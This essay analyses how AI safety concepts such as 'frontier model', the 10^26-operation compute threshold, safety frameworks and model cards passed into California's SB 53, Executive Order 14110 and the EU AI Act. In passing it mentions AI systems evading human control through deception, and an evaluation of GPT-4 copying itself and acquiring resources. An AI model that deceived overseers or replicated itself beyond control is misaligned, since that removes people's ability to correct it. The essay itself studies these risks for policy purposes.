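# How AI Companies' Safety Concepts Became Law: Frontier Models, Capability Thresholds and Safety Frameworks

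## What it means for law to borrow a company's safety concepts

Several of the laws that now govern the most advanced AI systems use concepts that the regulated companies wrote first. California's legislature acknowledged this in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. (*What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary, describes it as the first enforceable American framework for such systems.) In finding (l), part of the statute's opening list of reasons for the law, the legislature wrote that the major AI developers had already voluntarily made the writing, use and publication of safety frameworks "an industry best practice". It added that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory.

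The legislature faulted the developers who had done too little of this, not the contents of the frameworks that the leading developers had written. The same finding called for "standardized" reporting, but the operative text has each large developer describe its own approach to ten listed topics, so the law mostly standardizes which topics developers cover.

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and lawmakers use that amount as a rough proxy for how capable the model may be. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A safety framework is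 a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies give these documents various names, and SB 53 calls them "frontier AI frameworks".

### Four routes into law

A concept from a company's document can enter law in at least four ways.

1. As a definition: SB 53 gives "frontier model" a fixed legal meaning, a foundation model above 10^26 training operations.
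2. As a duty to write one's own plan: SB 53 obliges a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework of its own.
3. As deemed compliance for an existing kind of document: a developer that puts the information SB 53 demands into a system card or model card, the reports that companies already publish alongside their models, has met the duty.
4. As a code that gives a presumption of compliance: a company can show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and the code requires a safety framework.

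The important difference between these routes is who makes the decisions after the law passes. Once a definition is in the statute, the company has no further say in it, though whoever chose the threshold has already decided a good deal. If the law requires the company to write a plan, the company keeps control of the content because it can revise the plan, and under SB 53 it is expected to review the plan every year. Deemed compliance carries over a format more than any content.

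The EU's code is harder to classify. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) records that it was published on July 10, 2025, and that the European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, assessed it as adequate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified risk-management criteria. Officials can therefore check a company's framework against criteria that the company did not write alone. In practice, signing creates a presumption in the company's favour, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

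### Rules that firms write for themselves

The duty to write one's own plan is much older than AI. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach and developed a theory of it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The paper divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing an output, and classifies regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. A technology-based rule specifies the action, such as installing a particular filter, and a performance-based rule specifies the output, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures for them. The government prescribes what the plan must cover but leaves the choice of measures to the firm.

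Their clearest example is meat processing. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each processor lists the hazards at every stage of production and picks the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, monitors the limits and writes down what it will do if one is breached. The processor chooses the limits itself, and no agency approves the plan in advance. But inspectors may read the records and take their own samples, and a processor that ships contaminated meat is in violation even if its records are in order.

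Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for this approach is strongest where the government can neither measure the output cheaply nor prescribe one technology, because firms differ from each other or change quickly. AI seems to fit that description rather well, and Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the argument for AI directly in *Leashes, not guardrails*. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' summary of the paper, says that AI is too varied for fixed guardrails, so a flexible "leash" will work better. But one condition that favours management-based rules is that the government cannot check the result, and a regulator in that position, unlike the meat plant's, has little to fall back on when the plan is bad.

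The 2003 article also includes a small model of the firm's choice. Planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only after planning; beforehand it knows only the expected payoff, E(M). Without any law, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C and follows through if M turns out to be positive. The state can penalize firms that don't plan, or firms that plan but don't follow through, depending on which step firms lack the incentive to take. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms only to plan, but about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey had carried out at least some of the projects their planning identified.

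If the major developers were writing frameworks voluntarily, as finding (l) suggests, then E(M) exceeded C for them, and a penalty for not planning would change little. This inference assumes that the frameworks were working plans and not partly publicity. For those companies, a law could add enforcement at the second stage, when following the framework means delaying a profitable release. But the model also implies that a firm that expects the state to hold it to its plan benefits less from having one, so it has a reason to plan less, or to keep quiet about measures that would help the public at its own expense. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to implement needs, at a minimum, some rule that makes the planning itself visible.

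Braithwaite (1982) had earlier proposed a stricter design in *Enforced Self-Regulation*. The government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances, and an agency would either approve them or send them back as too weak. Citizens' groups would comment on the drafts, and the law would punish breaches of the final rules. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite later explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that such self-regulation is "enforced" in two senses: the state requires the firm to do it, and the state can enforce the rules that the firm wrote. Self-regulation under SB 53 is enforced in both senses, but a developer can publish its framework without an agency's approval.

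Braithwaite conceded that under his scheme, company lawyers would probably study the draft rules more closely than any official and slip provisions past the agency. He had no satisfactory answer, noting only that businesses find ways around every kind of rule. He opposed negotiating with individual firms over some hazards. He thought the limit on coal dust in mines, for example, should be national, and that a mine that could not meet it should go out of business.

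### Capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of the worry that a regulator may end up working for the industry. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit (reprinted in ProMarket, an economics publication). Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, defines regulatory capture more carefully, as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest.

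That definition of capture is demanding, because it requires showing that a policy was against the public interest, judged by what people could have known at the time, and that the industry brought it about. Kwak thinks much of American financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis does not meet it, since respectable arguments supported deregulation and a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. Yet regulators kept siding with the banks. The traditional explanations are bribes and the hope of a lucrative job, but Kwak wanted one that would also cover honest officials.

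He calls it cultural capture. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of them. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The economist Willem Buiter had already described the Federal Reserve's handling of the 2007–2008 panic as "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb the industry's aims and its perception of reality "as if by osmosis", without bribery or pressure.

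Kwak was writing about agencies, whereas legislators do much of the borrowing in the AI cases. He allows in a footnote that his ideas could apply to other parts of government, which seems right, but his evidence comes from bank supervision and psychology experiments, some with randomly formed groups. The larger difficulty is proving that social influence shaped a belief, since there are always several explanations for why a person holds one, and social influence works best on beliefs that have decent arguments behind them anyway. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, wrote: "I completely concede the identification problem." A statute that repeats a company's phrase is therefore weak evidence of cultural capture, because the legislator may have copied the phrase because it was good.

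### Two readings

The argument for borrowing is that it is efficient, because the companies train the models, run the tests and employ most of the people who understand the results. On this view, a legislature that started from scratch would write worse rules, and the technology would outrun them within a year or two. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest recent version of this case. It argues that acting early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 deals with this by trusting the companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

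The concepts have also had some use already, so engineers know the terms and the documents exist. A mandate therefore requires little new work from the leading companies, reaches the ones that lagged, and turns a promise that a company could drop into a duty backed by penalties. Brookings similarly argues that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies "already claim to follow", and so levels the playing field. Companies may not follow everything they claim to, however. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. That is evidence that other legislatures found the design usable, but not that it makes anyone safer.

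The unfavourable reading doesn't assume bad faith either. Lawmakers who borrow a concept also take on its omissions. A company writing a safety framework will tend to choose dangers it knows how to test for, and leave out those nobody there has thought about and some that would be expensive to address. Once the framework is a legal duty, officials check whether the company followed it, and it may be nobody's job to check whether it covers the right dangers. For example, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm from a single incident, so the duty doesn't cover damage that builds up across millions of small ones, regardless of who first proposed that limit.

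Finance offers a precedent. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, much as the Basel II accord did for banks generally. Kwak notes that this let the investment banks take on more debt relative to their capital, and that the Commission hardly used the oversight powers it received in return.

Legislators may be particularly exposed to this with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers who lack knowledge and seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) traces industry influence through the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI, where it shaped senators' understanding of the technology and of what government should do about it. If industry influence works mainly by shaping lawmakers' understanding,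 searching a bill for lobbyists' wording will miss most of it.

On both readings, the companies know more. The readings differ on whether a legislature can use that knowledge without also taking on the companies' interests, which seems to depend on whether somebody outside the company can reject what it wrote. The alternative matters too, because rules issued under a ministry's name are not necessarily freer of industry influence. Braithwaite reports that an official of the British drug industry's association told him many government regulations were written in the association's offices. People who worry about capture also draw opposite lessons from it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that capture need not be corrupt, and counts the difficulty of not deferring to companies' expertise as a reason to have no central AI regulator at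 all.

Legal texts can partly settle, one concept at a time, whether the law inherited companies' blind spots. This requires knowing who wrote the concept first, whether the law took a word or a whole procedure, what it changed and what it left out. If a university or a government wrote the concept before the companies did, the charge of inherited blind spots is much weaker. A legislature that altered a number or added a duty has at least thought about it, but the change may also be a concession to lobbying, so it matters whether it tightened or loosened the requirement. An omission is the best evidence there is of inherited blind spots when the company's own text had the same gap, but they cannot explain it when the company had made a commitment that legislators dropped.

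## The term "frontier model" and the computing-power threshold

SB 53's definition of a frontier model combines three elements with different origins. Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. AI companies and policy researchers who worked closely with them spread the word "frontier" in 2023. That autumn, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made the figure of 10^26 operations policy. Lawmakers may have inherited the companies' view of the problem through only one of these elements.

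SB 53's definition of a foundation model keeps the two Stanford conditions, broad training data and adaptability, and adds that the model must be "designed for generality of output". The definition therefore excludes narrow systems, such as one that only designs molecules, even if those molecules are dangerous.

### "Frontier" before the law

It is unclear when "frontier" was first applied to AI. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, dates "frontier AI" to as early as 2018. The term "foundation model" did not exist then, so any use that early must have been looser than the legal term. An explicit definition had appeared by May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, applied the word to models that roughly matched or beat the most capable existing ones and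 differed from them in scale, design or mix of abilities.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July of that year, tied the word to danger. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The "could" was deliberate, because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They gave four examples of such abilities:

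- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that frontier models needed special regulation because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Models also spread. Meta restricted access to LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Rules for particular uses, such as policing or power grids, would miss many of these risks.

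They proposed that experts and other interested groups set safety standards, that developers register and report to regulators, and that government make sure developers comply. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough, and considered licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them.

Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities and policy institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the lead author worked. The title page stated that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer.

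People inside the companies helped develop the concept, but the paper asked for stricter rules than California enacted. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. California's SB 53 does not require a licence.

Later in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its announcement described frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition no longer included danger. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the industry seemed to have converged on "frontier", and that people who used the word might therefore seem more sympathetic to industry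 than they were. It also noted that the word tends to be well received in Washington, where it recalls John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier". An alternative was "highly capable foundation model", which Microsoft had used in a policy paper in May 2023.

### The number and the executive order

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. In an appendix they suggested, as one option, treating any foundation model above some amount of training computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. They noted that this was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model, and estimated that the computing alone would cost about $100 million or more. They suggested that the threshold could also serve as a blanket exemption, so that small and academic developers below it would know that the rules did not apply to them.

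Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order contained two complementary definitions of "dual-use foundation model". The first was descriptive and covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. Under it, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

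The order's descriptive definition closely resembles the July paper. Both give weapons help for non-experts, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples. The paper describes evasion "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order uses the same phrase with "or" instead of "and". Either someone drafting the order used the paper or both texts drew on a common source.

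Neither the order's examples nor SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes persuasive disinformation. The omission did not come from the companies, at least at this stage, because a paper with co-authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had included the danger. American free-speech law may be the reason, though neither legal text includes an explanation. The EU's regime does cover large-scale manipulation, as CSIS notes.

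It is unclear who proposed 10^26 to the White House. The order doesn't explain the figure or credit anyone for it. The July appendix is an obvious possible source, but Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* (2025) names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the people who recommended the threshold, without saying when or to whom. Neither document shows who wrote the number into the order. Several people could also have arrived at it independently, since it was the next power of ten above outsiders' estimates of the largest training runs.

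President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature adopted the order's computing-power threshold anyway, as did New York's, which combined it with tests based on cost.

### Three definitions compared

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a lower threshold. It puts a general-purpose AI model in a stricter category, "with systemic risk", if the model has high-impact capabilities, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The company may argue that its model is an exception.

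| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Dual-use foundation model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Computing threshold | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| What the number does | Triggers reporting until officials set other conditions | Creates a presumption that the company can contest | Defines the category |
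| Can a smaller model qualify? | Under the descriptive definition, yes, but the interim reporting rule did not reach it | Yes, if the European Commission designates it | No |
| Who can change the number? | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission | The legislature |

California's text is the simplest of the three and the easiest to apply, but it is the only one with no test of danger. A foundation model is a frontier model if its developer used enough computation, even if the developer has shown it to be harmless, while a model trained with 9 x 10^25 operations falls below the threshold whatever it can do. A model that crossed the threshold in 2025 will still legally be a frontier model ten years later, when it may be far behind the best systems.

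The mismatch between the term and the threshold was visible before SB 53 passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models and includes R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples. DeepSeek has reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the base model behind R1, which comes to at most roughly 2 x 10^25 operations, assuming every chip ran constantly at its peak speed. A model that the state's own advisers called frontier is therefore apparently well below the state's threshold.

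California also dropped the order's lower threshold for biological models, returning to the scope that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. They had deliberately excluded narrow models, although they knew that researchers had used a drug-discovery system to identify over 40,000 highly toxic candidate molecules. They reasoned that people who build dangerous narrow models usually do so intentionally, or at least foresee the harm, so ordinary law can reach them more easily. That may be right about poisons designed on purpose, but the argument seems weaker for a university's biology model that strangers later misuse, which the order's lower threshold could have brought to officials' attention.

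### Counting the operations

Under *Senate Bill No. 53*, section 22757.11(i), the developer must count the computing power used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score.

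Suppose a company uses 8 x 10^25 operations for the original training run, which is below the threshold, and then another 3 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make the model better at mathematics and programming. The total is 1.1 x 10^26, so the model is now a frontier model, although neither stage would have crossed the threshold alone. The company becomes a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it also needs a safety framework. The duties can start before training is complete, since the statute covers a developer that has begun a run and intends to use that much computation.

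Now suppose the company releases the 8 x 10^25 model for anyone to download, and a second company trains it further. The finished model seems to meet the definition of a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company has done so. On that reading, the model is a frontier model but neither company owes the duties. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in 2023 and suggested light requirements for openly releasing models within one or two powers of ten of the threshold, but SB 53 has no such rule.

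Companies seldom publish the total number of computing operations behind a model, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. The law's transparency reports must include a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the number of operations, which decides whether the law applies. Outsiders therefore usually have to estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips reached.

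Running at full speed for 90 days, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 1.6 x 10^26 operations. If they averaged 40 percent of that speed, the total would be 6.2 x 10^25, well below the 10^26 threshold. At 65 percent, it would be just over. An outsider might learn the number of chips from a press release and still not know which side of the threshold the model is on. Reinforcement learning afterwards adds more operations, and the company may not disclose how many.

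CSIS reports that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, was tracking three models above 10^26 in May 2026. That count is better treated as a minimum, because it can include only models that outsiders have enough information to estimate. Developers know their own totals, and California has to rely on them to recognize that the law covers them, unless the Attorney General has reason to investigate.

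### Objections to the word and to the number

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) urges people to reject the term "frontier AI". One complaint is that the word "frontier" makes expansion sound like progress and directs attention to future systems and away from people whom AI harms now. Schneier and Sanders connect the word to American history, in which the idea of open territory gave settlers and companies an excuse to take what they wanted. They compare companies that train models on copyrighted work without clear legal permission to gold miners who staked private claims on public land. They also point to the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process disturbing material.

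In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking ahead about frontier systems, as long as people are humble about their predictions and stay within what present knowledge can reasonably support. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to address the risks of existing systems urgently, with frontier rules as only one part of a wider policy. American states do seem to have kept other subjects on the agenda, introducing hundreds of AI bills on a wide range of topics in the past few years, though bills have no effect until they pass. SB 53 would impose the same duties if the legislature had written "very large model" instead of "frontier model" throughout. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes far more present harm than the word "frontier" does.

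The objections to the threshold are more serious. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor in September 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Earlier in 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so such thresholds are likely to fail.

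Part of the problem is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Reason Foundation estimates that this efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, about 2.1 x 10^25 operations in October 2026 would achieve what took 10^26 when Biden signed the order three years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore misses newer models that are as capable as the older, less efficient ones it catches. The count also excludes improvements made after training, such as access to a search engine or a calculator.

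Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the drift and suggested a threshold that falls by formula, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. California instead has its Department of Technology recommend changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. LawAI describes a design in which the statute sets a general definition and an agency updates the technical details.

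Defenders of the threshold mostly accept that it is a poor measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards they need. Because a company plans its computation before training starts, it can know in advance whether the rules will apply, which would be impossible if they depended on tests of the finished model. The threshold is also simple, and only developers with a great deal of money can reach it. In its comments on the draft California report, LawAI compared thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary.

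A fixed threshold can invite evasion. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. An AI developer could similarly avoid SB 53 by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations. For the largest companies, this is probably not worth the loss in performance, since SB 53 mostly requires them to write and publish documents. These light duties also reduce the burden of covering a harmless model by mistake.

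A computing-power filter needs a second stage, though, and California's version is weakest there. Under the EU's law, the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a company can contest the classification of a model above it. SB 53 permits neither. The legislature acknowledged the first gap in finding (n), where it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

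## From model cards and system cards to legally required transparency reports

A developer that releases a model above SB 53's computing threshold must publish a transparency report with it. The developer can include the report in a model card or a system card, which AI companies had already been publishing for years. The model card is the older of the two and was designed for a different problem from the one SB 53 addresses.

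### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record about it. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses, so this concept also came largely from inside a company. The proposal was a response to failures that users had discovered. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with these products gave buyers little warning.

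The template has nine sections:

1. Model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
3. Factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
4. Metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses
8. Ethical considerations, including possible harms and the steps taken against them
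9. Caveats and recommendations

The seventh section contains the central demand, that developers should break results down by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

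One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The other card covers a program that rates how "toxic" a comment is. The program's first version did badly on text containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version performed more evenly.

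The template was much more lenient about training data. Where full details "may not be possible to provide in practice", for example because the data were proprietary, it called for basic information about how groups were distributed in the data. The sample card for the toxicity program describes its data as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended other checks as well, such as third-party audits.

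### The system card

A smile detector has one task, so its developer can list the conditions that matter and test each one, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer reporting format, notes that the guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

OpenAI's 2022 document on its image generator, DALL·E 2, drew on the model card but described the whole product, including the model, the filters on user requests, the usage rules and the monitoring. That is roughly what people now mean by a system card. Uneven treatment of groups was still a main subject. OpenAI reported that the generator overrepresented white people and Western settings by default, and tended to draw builders as men and flight attendants as women.

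The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) kept a section on such harms among many others, including sections on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its training computation or how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The 2019 template had accepted that developers would occasionally need to withhold details about their data, but OpenAI now did so as a general policy.

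OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model's risk in four categories: cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, ran to more than 100 pages and covered dangerous abilities and the company's safeguards at length. Both cards still included comparisons between groups. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o's voice feature worked equally well for speakers with different accents, and Anthropic tested its models for bias. But these comparisons were now a few tests among dozens and no longer the purpose of the document.

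### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes, so a system card released since then can also discharge a legal duty. Section 22757.12(c) of *Senate Bill No. 53* sets out that duty in four paragraphs. Under paragraph (1), every frontier developer must publish seven items before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time:

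- the address of its website
- a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Most companies would put these facts on a product page anyway. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less could meet the whole requirement in seven lines.

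Large frontier developers must add four summaries under paragraph (2). They cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. A developer may lawfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved. Because it does not have to publish the assessments themselves, readers cannot tell what it left out. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

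Under paragraph (3), the deemed-compliance clause, a developer complies if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card." The developer does not need a separate document, but the card must still contain each required item. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the same interpretation. Paragraph (4) encourages, but does not require, disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices."

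### Three sets of contents

The EU's counterpart for basic information is the Model Documentation Form in the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A separate Model Report, in the Safety and Security chapter, covers the severe risks of the most capable models. The table compares the form and SB 53's transparency report with the 2019 template.

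| Subject | 2019 model card | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Website, contact, release date | Provider, model name, proof of authenticity, release dates, parent models, licence |
| Languages | No separate field | Languages supported | Only as a feature of the data |
| Inputs and outputs | No separate field | Kinds of output | Kinds and maximum sizes of both |
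| Use | Intended uses and users, uses out of scope | Intended uses, general restrictions | Intended or prohibited uses, usage policy, suitable products |
| Factors and metrics | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons, preparation | No | Size, source and selection of test data |
| Training data | Yes, or a minimum if confidential | No | Sources, size, selection, cleaning, checks for bias |
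| Results | By group and combination of groups | Catastrophic risk only, large developers only | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | No, apart from catastrophic risk | No |
| Caveats and recommendations | Yes | No | No |
| Design and training method | Basic information | No | Architecture, size, training steps, reasons for main choices |
| Computation and energy | No | No | Yes |

The form is much longer than California's list, but most of its contents never reach the public. Each item has boxes showing whether it is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. Signatories give downstream providers the items meant for them, but officials must request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose. The European Commission's text only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

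The form gives different readers different amounts of detail about training computation. The AI Office can obtain the figure to two significant digits, national authorities can obtain only its order of magnitude, and downstream providers get nothing. California's transparency report omits the figure, but any member of the public there can read the report's risk summaries. Ordinary Europeans have no right to see the completed form.

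Neither regime requires performance results broken down by group. The form's nearest equivalent is a description of any measures "to detect identifiable biases" in the data, which doesn't show how well the model works for different people. California's SB 53 seems to keep a narrow version of the older "ethical considerations" heading. That heading covered risks, the people likely to be harmed and the steps taken to reduce those risks, and SB 53 requires much the same information, but only about catastrophic risk.

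These omissions have different explanations. SB 53 doesn't cover training data, which the companies had already stopped describing in detail, using the 2019 template as an excuse. But another California law does. The legislative digest at the head of *Senate Bill No. 53* notes that existing law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation of their training data if the system dates from 2022 or later. That law, Assembly Bill 2013, has no 10^26 threshold and so covers many more systems.

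Legislators left out group-by-group results when they limited the bill to catastrophic risk. The companies' blind spots can't explain that omission, because Google's researchers had called for such results and the companies' cards still contained some. Still, a company might well have welcomed it.

A lack of expertise does not explain California's short list either. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the working group that wrote the EU's Transparency chapter and a lead author of the report that California commissioned before SB 53. The EU group did have an advantage, because the AI Act's annexes already specified much of what the form had to include.

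### How good the documents are

In 2025, several companies released models before publishing their cards, or without publishing cards at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish its model card until April, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

SB 53 addresses late reports by requiring developers to publish them no later than the model. It also defines frontier models by a numerical threshold instead of the company's opinion. The law still leaves a gap, because the duty begins when a developer deploys a model, and giving third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A public preview with many users hardly fits that exception, but a company that labels its releases "experimental" might claim it.

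*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on contents. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they disclose a particular fact about their flagship model: 34 on the resources used to build it, 30 on the model and 36 on its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, six from information they gathered themselves and the others from reports that the companies prepared. The companies could then respond.

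The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The comparison between years is rough, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But part of the decline in scores was real, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

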